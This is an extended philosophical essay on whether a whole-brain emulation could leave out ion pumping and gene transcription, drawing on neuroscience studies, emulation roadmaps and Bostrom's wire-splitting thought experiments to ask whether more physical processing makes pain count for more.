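Picton, Nascimento and colleagues (2017), in *Sodium Pumps Mediate Activity-Dependent Changes in Mammalian Motor Networks*, found a dip of about 5 millivolts, also lasting about a minute, in spinal neurons from young mice. They kept spinal cords from newborn mice alive in a dish and used drugs to evoke the rhythm of walking. A moderate dose of ouabain, which slows the pumps, raised the frequency of the rhythm by about 40%. Monensin, which speeds up the pumps by letting more sodium into cells, lowered the frequency by about 70%. Dopamine made the dip last longer, so a chemical signal can adjust the pump's effect. These were isolated cords from very young animals, and drugs that disturb pumps everywhere can have side effects. Still, slowing the pumps and speeding them up had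 opposite effects on the rhythm, as one would expect if the pumps helped to set it.

The pump also affects touch, which is closer to pain than walking and swimming are. *The sodium-potassium pump is an information processing element in brain computation* (Forrest, 2014), a survey of this work, describes a touch neuron in the leech that fires longer bursts when something moves faster across the skin. After a minute of varied stimulation, a burst of a given length corresponds to a higher speed than it did at the start. Blocking the pump prevents this shift, so the pump helps determine what speed a burst indicates.

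*A Sodium-Pump-Mediated Afterhyperpolarization in Pyramidal Neurons* (Gulledge, Dasari and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar pump effect in mouse pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex and of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. A short train of spikes is enough to produce it. Physiologists disagree about the size of the effect, and some attribute most of the voltage dip after spikes in hippocampal cells at body temperature to potassium channels.

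The boldest claims concern Purkinje cells. In slices of cerebellum, these neurons can cycle through steady firing, bursts and silence, with each cycle lasting from 20 seconds to 20 minutes. In *The Sodium-Potassium Pump Controls the Intrinsic Firing of the Cerebellar Purkinje Neuron*, Forrest, Wall and colleagues (2012) built a detailed model in which the pump drives this cycle. The model also reproduced what happened in rat slices when they blocked the pump with ouabain. But they tuned many of the model's settings by hand until it produced the three-part pattern, so the pattern is weak evidence for the mechanism. The match with the ouabain recordings is stronger evidence, though they also set the simulated drug's time course by hand.

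A brain slice also lacks much of a Purkinje cell's normal input. In *Intracellular calcium dynamics permit a Purkinje neuron model to perform toggle*, Forrest concedes that the three-part pattern probably does not occur in a living animal, because input at a natural rate stops the bursts. Long silences still occur, and he suspects that the pump causes them.

Other neurons hardly respond to changes in pumping. Forrest cites rat motor neurons that kept firing much as before after ouabain blocked a substantial proportion of their pumps, while a much smaller dose transformed the firing of Purkinje cells. The comparison is imperfect because animals and cell types have different forms of the pump, and ouabain blocks some forms more readily than others. Even within one neuron, different pumps may do different jobs. Picton and colleagues note that one common form runs well below capacity at rest,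 so it can speed up when sodium rises. Hachoumi and colleagues contrast such "dynamic" pumps with others that work all the time and help maintain the resting voltage.

Ion pumping is therefore upkeep in some cells, part of the signalling in others, and often both. This supports Tomasik's second premise better than he does, but it also makes the woman and her emulation less different. Where variations in pumping change her neurons' signals, a model that ignored them would eventually fire differently from her brain. A working emulation must therefore include their effect, if only as one extra variable per neuron, and can leave out only the pumping that doesn't affect her signals.

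### Genes and long-term memory

Gene transcription is also partly upkeep. Neurons transcribe genes to replace worn-out proteins, and as long as the replacements match the originals, the cell signals as it did before. But neurons also transcribe certain genes in response to their own activity.

When a synapse is strongly active, calcium ions enter the receiving cell. They set off a chain of enzyme reactions that reaches the nucleus and adds phosphate groups to CREB, a protein attached to the DNA. CREB then helps assemble the machinery that copies nearby genes into RNA. The quickest genes respond within minutes. They include *Fos*, whose protein returns to the nucleus and switches on further genes, and *Arc*, whose protein helps adjust the number of neurotransmitter receptors at synapses. A burn can start this process. *Induction of c-fos-like protein in spinal cord neurons following sensory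 stimulation* (Hunt, Pini and Evan, 1987) reports Fos-like protein in rats' spinal neurons within hours of painful stimulation of the skin.

The classic way to find out what the new RNA and protein do is to block their production. In the 1960s Bernard Agranoff and his colleagues trained goldfish to cross a barrier in their tank to avoid a shock. Fish that received puromycin, which blocks protein synthesis, just before training learned at the normal rate but had largely forgotten the task when tested days later. Fish that received the drug an hour or so after training remembered it. Actinomycin D, which blocks transcription, also prevented lasting memory.

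Montarolo, Goelet and colleagues found the same division at a single connection (*A critical period for macromolecular synthesis in long-term heterosynaptic facilitation in Aplysia*, 1986). They grew sensory and motor neurons from a sea slug together in a dish. One pulse of serotonin strengthened the connection for minutes, and five strengthened it for more than a day. Drugs that blocked transcription or protein synthesis during the pulses prevented the longer change but not the short one.

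Drugs like these disturb much besides memory, and an animal that fails to recall something may not have lost the memory entirely. Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, trained mice to fear a particular box and then blocked protein synthesis. The mice no longer froze in the box. But they did freeze when the researchers shone light on the neurons that had been active during training, which had been made sensitive to light, so some of the memory had survived without the new proteins. The synapses of those neurons had not strengthened as they usually do, which may be why ordinary cues no longer worked.

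In *Thalamocortical transcriptional gates coordinate memory stabilization*, Terceros, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how memories last for weeks. They devised a task in which mice formed several memories but kept only some. They tracked gene activity in the cortex and in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and found successive waves of transcription that distinguished the memories that lasted. When they disabled individual genes that control these waves, the mice still formed memories normally. But mice without *Camta1* failed to keep them over days, and mice without *Tcf4* or *Ash1l* failed to keep them over weeks.

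By the criterion, gene transcription that responds to activity is part of the signalling over a long enough period, because it varies with what a neuron has been doing and systematically changes what that neuron and its neighbours do days later. An emulation that had to match the woman for a month would not need genes, but it would need rules that strengthen and preserve its connections as her genes do.

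### Slow processes and brief experiences

Spikes, pump effects and gene activity differ in speed by many orders of magnitude.

| Process | Typical timescale | What it does to signals |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | About a millisecond | It is the signal |
| Pump effect after heavy firing | Several seconds to about a minute | Makes the neuron harder to excite |
| First transcription after activity | Minutes | Nothing until the cell has made proteins |
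| New proteins at synapses | Hours to days | Help to keep connections strong |
| Later waves of transcription | Days to weeks | Help to keep memories from fading |

In January 2025, a speaker at a brain emulation workshop in Stockholm argued that this whole range matters. The talk's summary, Lifeboat Foundation's *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation (slides)*, stresses biological phenomena that operate over milliseconds to years and may affect the computations underlying experience. But a process can affect a person's experiences over a lifetime without being part of any particular experience.

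Suppose the woman's first stab of pain lasts half a second. A much slower process may still be part of it, even though a process that hardly changes in half a second cannot follow the pain's rise and fall. The tension of a guitar string drifts over days, but its tension when someone plucks it helps determine the note. Similarly, a pump current that changes slowly still flows during the half second and affects which neurons reach their threshold.

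Because the current changes so slowly, it acts as a fixed setting for that half second. If a neuron's voltage is 5 millivolts below rest and recovers evenly over a minute, it changes by about 0.04 millivolts in half a second, while a single spike swings the voltage by around 100 millivolts. Any steady current of the same size would have the same effect on the spikes. Pulver and Griffith's experiment supports this. When they cancelled the dip by injecting current through an electrode, the delay before the next spike shortened at once. The neuron's firing depended on its voltage, whether a pump or an electrode had set it.

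By contrast, transcription during the half second comes too late to affect what happens in it, because the cell needs many minutes to turn new RNA into working protein. If all transcription in the woman's brain stopped the instant she touched the pan, the proteins already in place would carry the signals exactly as before. This is consistent with Agranoff's goldfish, which learned to avoid the shock at the normal rate while a drug blocked protein synthesis, the step after transcription. Earlier transcription matters to the burn because it supplied the channels and receptors that the woman's neurons are using. Transcription during the burn can affect only what comes later, such as how sore her hand is that evening and whether she remembers the pan.

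Whether a process is too slow to belong to an experience depends on how long the experience lasts. Pump currents can rise and fall during a throbbing pain that lasts ten minutes, and genes can switch on and off during a low mood that lasts a month.

This reasoning assumes that a process is part of an experience only if it affects the signals while the experience lasts. Someone could argue instead that everything living tissue does at the time is part of what the person feels, even if it doesn't affect the signals. They would then need another reason to count the copying of a gene as part of the woman's pain but not the growth of her hair.

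## How much simpler than a brain an emulation could be

A working emulation needs to reproduce only the effects that pumps and genes have on the woman's signals, so it can leave out a good deal. In his Reducing Suffering essay on brain size, Tomasik expects a future emulation to be, in some sense, "vastly simpler than a biological brain". He doesn't say which sense, and a machine can be simpler than a brain in one way and more complicated in another.

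### Four meanings of "simpler"

One machine can be simpler than another because it contains less matter, undergoes fewer physical events each second, has a shorter complete description, or has fewer parts that do different jobs. It can be simpler in one of these ways but not in the others.

An engineer could write a program that simulates the few thousand transistors in a pocket calculator's chip, wire by wire, and run it on a laptop. To add 2 and 3, the laptop would have to calculate the voltage on every simulated wire, and each calculation would take many switching events in the laptop's own chips. So the laptop contains more matter than the calculator, and far more happens in it. But the program is fairly easy to describe, because it needs the chip's wiring diagram and some rules for transistors, while a complete description of the calculator would have to cover every atom in its plastic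 case. The program and the calculator have equally many functional parts, because every register and adder on the chip has a counterpart in the program.

Now suppose the engineer moves the program, unchanged, to a future computer the size of a grain of sand. That computer contains less matter than the calculator, but more may happen in it each second. If the engineer instead replaces the program with a single line that adds two numbers, the laptop's weight and the answers stay the same, but the registers and adders are gone.

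The simulation looks simpler than the calculator only if we compare the program with the physical calculator. A complete description of the laptop would be longer than one of the calculator. Someone who says that an emulation is simpler than a brain may be making the same uneven comparison.

Tomasik's argument gives more weight to more complex functional behaviour, and the last of the four meanings seems closest to that. Description length is a bad substitute because a complete description of a warm brain would mostly give the positions of its water molecules, and a bathtub of water needs a long description for the same reason. Counting physical events would give a brain more weight for being inefficient. Tomasik imagines two brains that differ only in that one uses far less efficient algorithms, and he doubts that the inefficient one should count for more in direct proportion to its extra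 steps. Counting functional parts is also a problem because someone has to decide what a separate job is. A neuron's many identical pumps could count as many parts or as one job done many times.

### The ladder of 2008

How much an emulation leaves out depends on its level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, describes eleven levels. They adapted the list from one that John Fiala had proposed at a workshop. At level 1, a program represents the mind as a few high-level modules and contains nothing like a neuron. Level 11 includes quantum interactions between molecules. For most levels, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much storage a human emulation would need and how many calculations per second it would take to run at normal speed.

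| Level | What it adds | Storage (terabytes) | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 | $10^{18}$ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents | 10,000 | $10^{22}$ |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | $10^{6}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, gene expression | $10^{7}$ | $10^{26}$ |
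| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins join together | $10^{8}$ | $10^{27}$ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where they are in the cell | $10^{9}$ | $10^{30}$ |
| 10. Single molecules | Position and speed of each molecule | $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ | $10^{43}$ |

The processing estimates come from multiplying three rough numbers. At level 6, for instance, Sandberg and Bostrom assume $10^{16}$ small compartments with 100 substances in each, which makes $10^{18}$ quantities to track. If the computer updates each quantity 10,000 times a second, and each update takes 1,000 calculations, the total is $10^{25}$ calculations per second.

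Tomasik's argument is about a human "simulated only to the neuronal level of detail", which is roughly level 4. His examples of low-level activity appear at higher levels. Ion concentrations, which pumps control, appear at level 5. Neurotransmitter concentrations appear at level 6, as would ATP, since it is one of the cell's small molecules. Gene expression appears at level 7. An emulation at level 7 would therefore represent everything on his list, but only as changing concentrations. It would not simulate individual pumps.

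The table also shows that how much simpler one emulation is than another depends on whether we compare storage or calculations. Going from level 4 to level 5 adds only a quarter to the storage but multiplies the calculations by 10,000. Going from level 4 to level 9 multiplies the storage by about 100,000 and the calculations by a trillion, so the two measures of how much simpler level 4 is than level 9 differ by a factor of about ten million.

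In an informal poll that Sandberg and Bostrom held at the workshop, most attendees thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9, but that most of the emulation could run at level 4 or 5 once researchers understood what they were doing. If so, engineers might give the woman's emulation a series of upgrades, each removing some chemistry that turned out to make no difference. On Tomasik's view, each upgrade could reduce the emulation's moral weight a little, even though it would think and complain exactly as before.

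Some of the estimates have proved to be poor forecasts. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that a million dollars could buy enough processing power for level 4 by 2019 if supercomputers kept improving at their recent rate, or by 2042 if prices followed those of ordinary computers. Supercomputers reached $10^{18}$ calculations per second in the 2020s, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such a machine at $600 million.

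The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who had attended the workshop, made a more serious criticism. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he says that those involved largely agree that the document wasn't really a roadmap. It concentrates on scanning the brain's structure and does not deal explicitly with *system identification*, the problem of working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. Koene considers that problem fundamental to the question of how much detail an emulation needs. A scan can show that a neuron contains a certain protein, but deciding whether an emulation can leave the protein out requires knowing what the neuron would do without it.

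### What the 2025 report asks for

Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still gave the roadmap's range of $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ calculations per second, which corresponds to levels 3 to 9. They also repeated its storage range of $5 \times 10^{15}$ to $1.12 \times 10^{28}$ bits, but the upper figure looks like a misprint in the roadmap. It comes from an estimate that assumes $10^{11}$ neurons with $10^4$ compartments each and 14 bytes per compartment, which multiply to $1.12 \times 10^{17}$ bits.

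Zanichelli and colleagues concentrate on what researchers most often say an emulation needs: the electrical activity of single neurons, a map of their connections, and molecular labels that distinguish types of cell and synapse. The labels matter for Tomasik's argument because building an emulation can require information about molecules that the emulation doesn't simulate when it runs. For example, engineers might have to measure which channel proteins a neuron has to set its threshold correctly, but the emulation would represent that threshold as a number, without simulating the proteins.

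Many other things might prove necessary, including hormones, ion concentrations, the brain's non-neuronal cells (glia), direct electrical connections between neurons, and the diffusion of signalming molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues chose not to discuss gene transcripts or proteins in any detail, so the fact that they say little about genes is not evidence that an emulation could do without them.

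They estimate how much computation two kinds of emulation would need. One uses leaky integrate-and-fire units, which take between 4 and 40 calculations per millisecond. The other gives each neuron five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and includes synapses that weaken with use and recover over a few seconds. For a mouse, their estimates for the two kinds range from 0.3 million to 4 million calculations per second for each neuron. If human neurons need about as much computation, a human brain with 86 billion of them would need at most around $3 \times 10^{17}$ calculations per second. That is less than the roadmap's figure for level 4, although the more detailed emulation uses the equations of level 5. The difference is mostly because the roadmap allowed 10,000 compartments per neuron and the newer estimate allows five.

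Neither kind of emulation could form new lasting memories, because both leave out long-term changes in synapses. They also leave out glia and the slower chemical signals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond. A copy of the woman built this way might pull its hand off the pan and complain, but it would not remember the pan the next day. So these figures are for a less complete emulation than the one in Tomasik's argument.

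At the other extreme, a program can simulate individual atoms. Researchers use such programs to study single ion channels, but even on powerful hardware a simulation can usually cover no more than a few microseconds, while many important processes in a neuron take milliseconds or seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. If emulating a brain required that much detail, there would be no emulations whose moral weight we could debate.

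### Scale separation

An emulation might not have to simulate a brain's atoms if the brain has scale separation, which means that its behaviour at one scale can be predicted without tracking the details of finer scales. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser. Its light comes from a huge number of atoms interacting with an electromagnetic field, but physicists can predict how the beam grows and fades from a few large-scale quantities. Computers also have scale separation, because a programmer can predict what a program will do without knowing the currents in the chip. A turbulent fluid lacks it, because small eddies keep changing the large ones, so no coarse description is enough.

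A simple pair of equations shows how the details can drop out. Let $x$ be a slow quantity that we want to predict and $y$ a fast one that influences it:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{y^*(x) - y}{\varepsilon}$$

The second equation says that $y$ moves towards a value $y^*(x)$ that depends on $x$, and that it gets there in a time of roughly $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, $y$ has always more or less arrived, so we can put $y^*(x)$ in its place:

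$$\frac{dx}{dt} \approx f\big(x,\, y^*(x)\big)$$

The model no longer includes the fast quantity but keeps its effect on $x$. Modellers often do this with the sodium channels that start a spike, because these channels respond to voltage changes faster than almost anything else in the cell.

The trick depends on $y$ being fast, and small things are not always fast. An ion pump is only a few nanometres across, yet the sodium level it helps restore can take a minute to return to normal. A model of a neuron in which this matters has to track sodium as a separate variable, though it still doesn't need to include the individual pumps.

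Sandberg and Bostrom treat scale separation in the brain as an assumption that research has to check, and say that brain emulation would be infeasible without it. They mention one reason for caution, an experiment by Houweling and Brecht (2008) in which stimulating single neurons could influence an animal's sensory decisions. The experiment shows that a disturbance in one cell can affect behaviour, but not that a disturbance in one molecule can, though quite a small disturbance might determine whether a neuron very close to its threshold fires.

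The economist Robin Hanson, who also attended the workshop, has a general argument that brains should have this property. Brains process signals, and a signal processor has to protect its signals from everything else that goes on inside it. An ear that responded to its own blood flow as strongly as to sounds would hear poorly. So we should expect what a signal processor does with its signals to be much simpler than the mechanism that does it. This seems right for designed devices, because engineers take care to isolate the signal. Evolved systems don't have to keep signaling separate from upkeep. In fly larvae, for example, neurons use the same pumps for upkeep and for tracking recent spikes. But even there, the pumps contribute only one slowly changing quantity to the signaling, as Hanson would predict.

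Critics of the idea that a mind is a kind of program raise a harder objection, about *causal closure*. A set of quantities is causally closed if their present values alone determine how they will change. ATP levels affect firing in some neurons, so an emulation that ignores ATP is not closed. Adding ATP doesn't close it, because the speed at which ATP spreads through the cell depends on temperature, electric fields and the state of other molecules, each of which depends on further things. It seems we can stop adding quantities only at fundamental physics.

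This argument proves too much, because it would also imply that nobody could emulate a pocket calculator. A calculator's bits are not causally closed either, since heat or a stray particle from space can flip one. Emulation requires only approximate closure, with outside influences small enough to treat as noise. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a standard of this kind. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so an emulation will sooner or later drift away from the brain it copies. But a brain also contains a lot of random noise, so if we could run the woman's afternoon twice with her molecules jostling differently, the two afternoons would drift apart as well. If an emulation's errors were smaller than this noise, its version of the afternoon would be practically impossible to distinguish from one her own brain could have produced.

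A better version of the objection is that there are so many candidate processes below the level of the neuron that we should expect at least one to matter. Nobody has shown that ATP dynamics, electric fields, or any other single process is crucial to how neurons compute. But with twenty candidates and a 10% chance for each, the chance that at least one is crucial would be $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. This assumes that the chances are independent, which they probably aren't.

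That seems plausible, but a process that unexpectedly matters might still be simple to emulate. If each of the twenty turned out to matter and required one more variable per neuron, the emulation would still be far less detailed than a cell. The objection holds only if at least one process has a large effect and no simple rule can replace it. Some effects of ATP might even be defects, and leaving those out would remove a source of error.

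*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) offers some evidence from genetics that small molecular differences can add up. Studies with over 200,000 participants have linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence test scores, each with a tiny effect. Researchers understand the mechanism of one gene, *COMT*, fairly well. It makes an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and people with a common variant of it have better working memory. But an emulation could probably capture this with one number for how quickly dopamine disappears. Many of the other genes may have acted while the brain was developing, in which case a scan of the finished wiring would already include their effects.

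Linssen and Koene also cast doubt on the idea of a sharp cut-off. A detailed model of one neuron may have thousands of compartments, which modellers can merge until only a few are left. The error grows gradually as they do so, and there is no established rule for when to stop. Scale separation in neurons may therefore be a matter of degree, and the right level of detail may depend on how much error someone will accept.

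### Neurons, flies and worms

Work on single neurons suggests that the simplest units leave out something important. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of one pyramidal neuron from the cortex. They needed a deep network, in which signals pass through several layers of simple units. When they removed NMDA receptors, a type of neurotransmitter receptor, from the neuron, a much shallower network was enough.

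The experiment shows that one leaky integrate-and-fire unit is a poor stand-in for such a cell. People sometimes also cite it as evidence that neurons are too complicated to emulate, but the successful network reproduced the neuron's signals with layers of arithmetic and contained no ions, proteins or genes. Scale separation predicts that this kind of replacement can work. However, the neuron was itself a detailed computer model, so the experiment could not detect the effects of anything the model's makers had left out. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Joseph Carlsmith (2020) for the view that two to five compartments are often enough to capture how a neuron's dendrites and cell body interact, though others use hundreds.

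The most encouraging evidence that a simple emulation of a whole brain could work comes from the fruit fly. Researchers have mapped all the connections in an adult fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the map into a model with very simple spiking neurons. Models of this kind have correctly predicted how neurons respond in the circuits for feeding and grooming, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu. If wiring plus crude neurons can predict which cells respond when a fly tastes food, then the rest of the cell hardly matters for that purpose. But feeding and grooming are favourable cases because they are quick and mostly innate. These results don't show whether such a model could learn from a bad meal or behave differently when hungry.

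The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, so it ought to be easier to emulate than the fly. But Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head, recorded the activity of the others, and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often went where the wiring diagram did not predict. Many fast effects depended on neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release and that can reach other cells without passing through a synapse. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them.

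A neuropeptide that travels from one neuron to another is a signal between cells, so this result isn't evidence that ion pumps matter. The wiring diagram lacked a second communication system at the same scale. An emulation could add that system as a second map, showing which cells release which peptides and which cells respond, and still leave out what happens inside each cell. Biologists have already matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors in the worm. The result is evidence that a map of synapses would not be enough. The woman's emulation would have to copy more kinds of signal, but not necessarily more chemistry.

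Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models on ten aspects of realism, and none scored high on all ten. The best worm models crawl in a realistic zigzag, while the largest simulations, at close to human scale, mainly test whether computers can run a simulation that large.

### Testing for what is missing

To find out whether removing a process from an emulation matters, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building a model at the highest possible resolution and then simplifying it until someone notices a difference. That would be the cleanest test, but nobody has such a model of a brain.

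Most existing tests compare a model with recordings. In ZAPBench, a benchmark for models of the zebrafish larva, a model receives ten seconds of activity from over 70,000 neurons and has to predict the next thirty seconds. The score is the average error per neuron. Zador and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2023, the "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if it behaves like a real one in new surroundings. A model could pass without containing anything like a brain, so the test can't distinguish an emulation from a simulation.

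Recordings have a similar weakness. Models with different settings can produce the same activity, and a model that matches the recordings well may still be wrong in other circumstances. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to intervene as well, for instance by switching neurons on or off with light and checking whether the model responds as the animal does.

Linssen and Koene also want to test the whole person across a wide range of skills. They define *fidelity* as how closely the model's behaviour matches that of the original individual, or of brains of that type. Because computing costs money, they expect different companies to offer emulations at different prices, with different details left out. They admit that the effects of some processes, such as a cell's metabolism, could be very hard to detect in behaviour without a specific test.

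A fidelity test might miss a process because the test is too short. A ZAPBench prediction covers thirty seconds, so it would miss nearly everything that gene transcription does, though a longer test would fix that. But a test of any length would miss a process that makes no difference to any signal or behaviour. Tomasik's argument depends on activity of this kind, and fidelity tests can't show whether it has moral weight, because they measure only differences in what the brain or the person does.

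### The computer's own physics

Tomasik concedes that computers have low-level activity of their own, which matters a lot for any machine that exists today. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a recent human-scale model, with simplified neurons, that needed 14,000 graphics processors. If each draws a few hundred watts, together they use several megawatts, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. The brain is much simpler than that machine if we measure simplicity by the amount of matter or the number of physical events.

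The more efficient computers that Tomasik has in mind might reverse the comparison, depending on the level of detail. Ordinary computing requires a minimum amount of energy, because erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules as heat. Suppose each calculation erases 100 bits, which is an invented figure. A computer that used only this minimum could then run the roadmap's level 4 on about a third of a watt, level 5 on about 3,000 watts, and level 6 on about 3 megawatts.

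So on the 2008 estimates, only the spiking network could run on less power than the brain it copies. However, the five-compartment neurons of the 2025 report would need only about a tenth of a watt, and a *reversible* computer, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go below the limit. Still, the calculation shows that Tomasik's premise about future hardware is safest for coarse emulations. If the woman's emulation had to track her metabolism molecule by molecule, the computer might well have more low-level activity than she does.

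A defender of the brain could reply that the amount of activity doesn't matter, because the computer's activity has the wrong relation to the emulated mind. Engineers design chips so that electrical details don't affect how a program runs. The voltage in a transistor can vary within a certain range and still count as a 1, and the program runs the same way whether the chip is at 40 degrees or 50. By the test that separates upkeep from signalling, nearly all of this electrical detail is upkeep or noise.

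But the same is true of any pumping the emulation leaves out. If activity that doesn't affect the mind's signals counts in a neuron, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count in a chip.

Brains and computers differ in where the activity happens. When the woman burns her hand, the neurons that respond must pump out more sodium, so the extra work happens in the cells that carry the pain. In a computer, the same transistors may update a simulated neuron involved in pain at one moment and one involved in vision at the next. Whether they work harder during the pain depends on how the programmer wrote the software.

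Sandberg and Bostrom describe two ways to write it. A *time-driven* program updates every neuron at every step, whether or not anything has happened to it. An *event-driven* program does nothing until a spike arrives. With $N$ neurons, an average firing rate $F$, $p$ synapses per neuron and a time step of $\Delta t$, the work that each does per second is roughly

$$W_{\text{time}} = c_U \frac{N}{\Delta t} + c_P\, F N p, \qquad W_{\text{event}} = c_E\, F N p$$

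where $c_U$ is the cost of updating a neuron, $c_P$ the cost of delivering a spike, and $c_E$ the cost of handling a spike in the event-driven program. Take their example of one spike per second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The time-driven program then makes 10,000 updates and 10,000 deliveries per neuron every second. If an update costs ten times as much as a delivery, doubling the firing rate adds only 9% to the computer's work. In the event-driven program it doubles the work.

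The woman's emulation would say the same things with either program, but the hardware's activity would rise and fall with the firing of the emulated neurons in one and stay nearly constant in the other, whether she was in agony or asleep. Someone who thinks low-level activity adds weight only when it follows what the mind is doing would have to say that the programmer's choice of method affects how much the pain matters. Counting all low-level activity avoids this conclusion, but it means counting everything the computer does, including what it does while waiting.

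Different hardware would narrow the gap. Linssen and Koene mention analog "neuromorphic" chips, which use physical voltages and currents in place of stored numbers. Engineers could give each emulated neuron its own circuit on such a chip. Electrical noise, small differences between components and unwanted coupling between neighbouring circuits would then affect when the emulated neurons fire, much as the chemistry of the woman's cells affects when her neurons fire.

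## Whether more physical processing makes an experience count for more

Two computers could run the same emulation with very different amounts of physical activity. If low-level activity multiplies the weight of an experience, the emulated woman's pain would count for more on the computer with more activity, even though it felt the same on both. A simpler case, in which hardly anything changes except the amount of physical processing, can help us judge whether that is plausible.

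### Splitting the wires

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state of severe pain produce two painful experiences or only one. He argues that they produce two. If there were only one, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, so hedonists would have no objection to it. And if the universe is infinite, which he thinks quite likely, every possible state of a human brain already exists somewhere, so on the one-experience view nobody could cause any new pain.

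He then imagines a computer made of copper wires, running a program that has conscious experiences. (He assumes that such a program is possible.) Each wire goes through four steps:

1. Current flows along the wire.
2. Someone imagines a flat plane running lengthwise down the middle of the wire. No current crosses it.
3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into the wire where the imaginary plane was.
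4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

The memory and logic gates go through the same steps, which results in two computers running the same program and so, by the argument about copies, two experiences. The second experience must have begun at step 3, because imagining a plane does nothing to a wire, and step 4 only moves apart two things that were already insulated from each other.

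Yet the insulation doesn't change any of the currents, so it may seem too small a change to create a mind. In his essay on brain size, Tomasik sets out what follows if it creates nothing. Each half must then contain half as much experience as the original. If $E(w)$ is the amount of experience in a computer with wires of thickness $w$, then

$$E(w) = 2\,E(w/2)$$

The same reasoning works for three slices or a hundred, so the amount of experience would be proportional to the thickness of the wires. A computer with wires twice as thick would contain twice as much pain while running the same program. If so, adding physical material can increase the amount of experience, and it would be less strange if ion pumps also increased it.

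Bostrom rejects this inference because the insulation changes what *would* happen in other circumstances. Before step 3, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow around it through the lower half, which the insulation now prevents. If the two halves received different inputs, each would now carry out its own computation. Bostrom calls the halves "counterfactually unlinked", and he thinks this makes them two minds. On his view $E(w) = E(w/2)$, the insulation doubles the total, and thickness alone adds nothing. Tomasik says he may agree.

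Another of Bostrom's circuits is more like a neuron. He doubles every logic gate but joins the outputs of each pair before they reach the next pair. He denies that this doubles the experience, because the two paths are separate for only one gate at a time, and a single gate does far too little to support an experience. Part of the experience would exist twice only if the paths stayed separate through a large part of the program for long enough.

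The pumps and channels in the woman's neurons also work in parallel, and their combined currents affect the voltage across the membrane. By Bostrom's standard, giving a neuron twice as many pumps, each doing half as much, would not increase the amount of pain she has.

### Less pain that feels the same

Bostrom accepts that the amount of experience can vary without any change in how it feels. He imagines a computer whose logic gates give the right answer only 99% of the time. A program that needed a thousand operations would perform them all correctly about once in 23,000 attempts. If an attempt succeeds by luck, has the computer really run the program, and was there an experience?

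Bostrom thinks it implausible that experience disappears at some exact degree of unreliability. He concludes that experience comes in fractions, so a machine could produce, say, 0.85 of a pain. To the subject, 0.85 of a pain would feel just like a whole pain. There would be less pain only in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have the same headache.

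This gives a realist a way to accept a multiplier, since two pains could feel identical and still differ in quantity. Duration is a more familiar example of quantity, since a longer pain can be worse without being more intense. The Global Priorities Institute lists as an open question whether to measure duration by the clock or by how long the pain seems to last.

But in Bostrom's example the quantity of experience depends on reliability, and the woman's brain may be no more reliable than the computer. Many synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, while the transistors in a working computer almost never make a mistake. By this reasoning the emulation might contain slightly *more* pain than she does. A defender of the brain could say that the noise is part of what a brain computes rather than a fault, which would remove the emulation's advantage but wouldn't give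 the woman one. Her pumps would increase the quantity only by keeping her neurons reliable, and a chip can be reliable without pumps.

A difference in quantity would also be impossible to notice. If engineers replaced a person's neurons one at a time and the quantity of their pain fell by half, the pain would feel the same to them throughout, so asking them about it would not reveal the change.

### A computer made of water

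Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's *slicing problem* is a version of Bostrom's case that uses water instead of electricity. A stream in a pipe stands for 1, and an empty pipe stands for 0. In an AND gate, two jets of water collide and fall into a cup that leads to the output pipe, while a single jet shoots past the cup and down a drain. Swapping the drain and the output makes an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one jet is on. With enough gates and water, an engineer could in principle build a computer that runs any program.

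The gates are the same from front to back, so a thin sheet can slide in and divide every stream lengthwise. The engineer adds a button that inserts or removes the sheet. With the sheet in place, there are two independent computers and no water passes between them, but the total amount of water stays the same. If each computer has its own experience, then the button can create or remove a mind. If the pipes were wide enough, ten rounds of slicing would turn one pain into 1,024.

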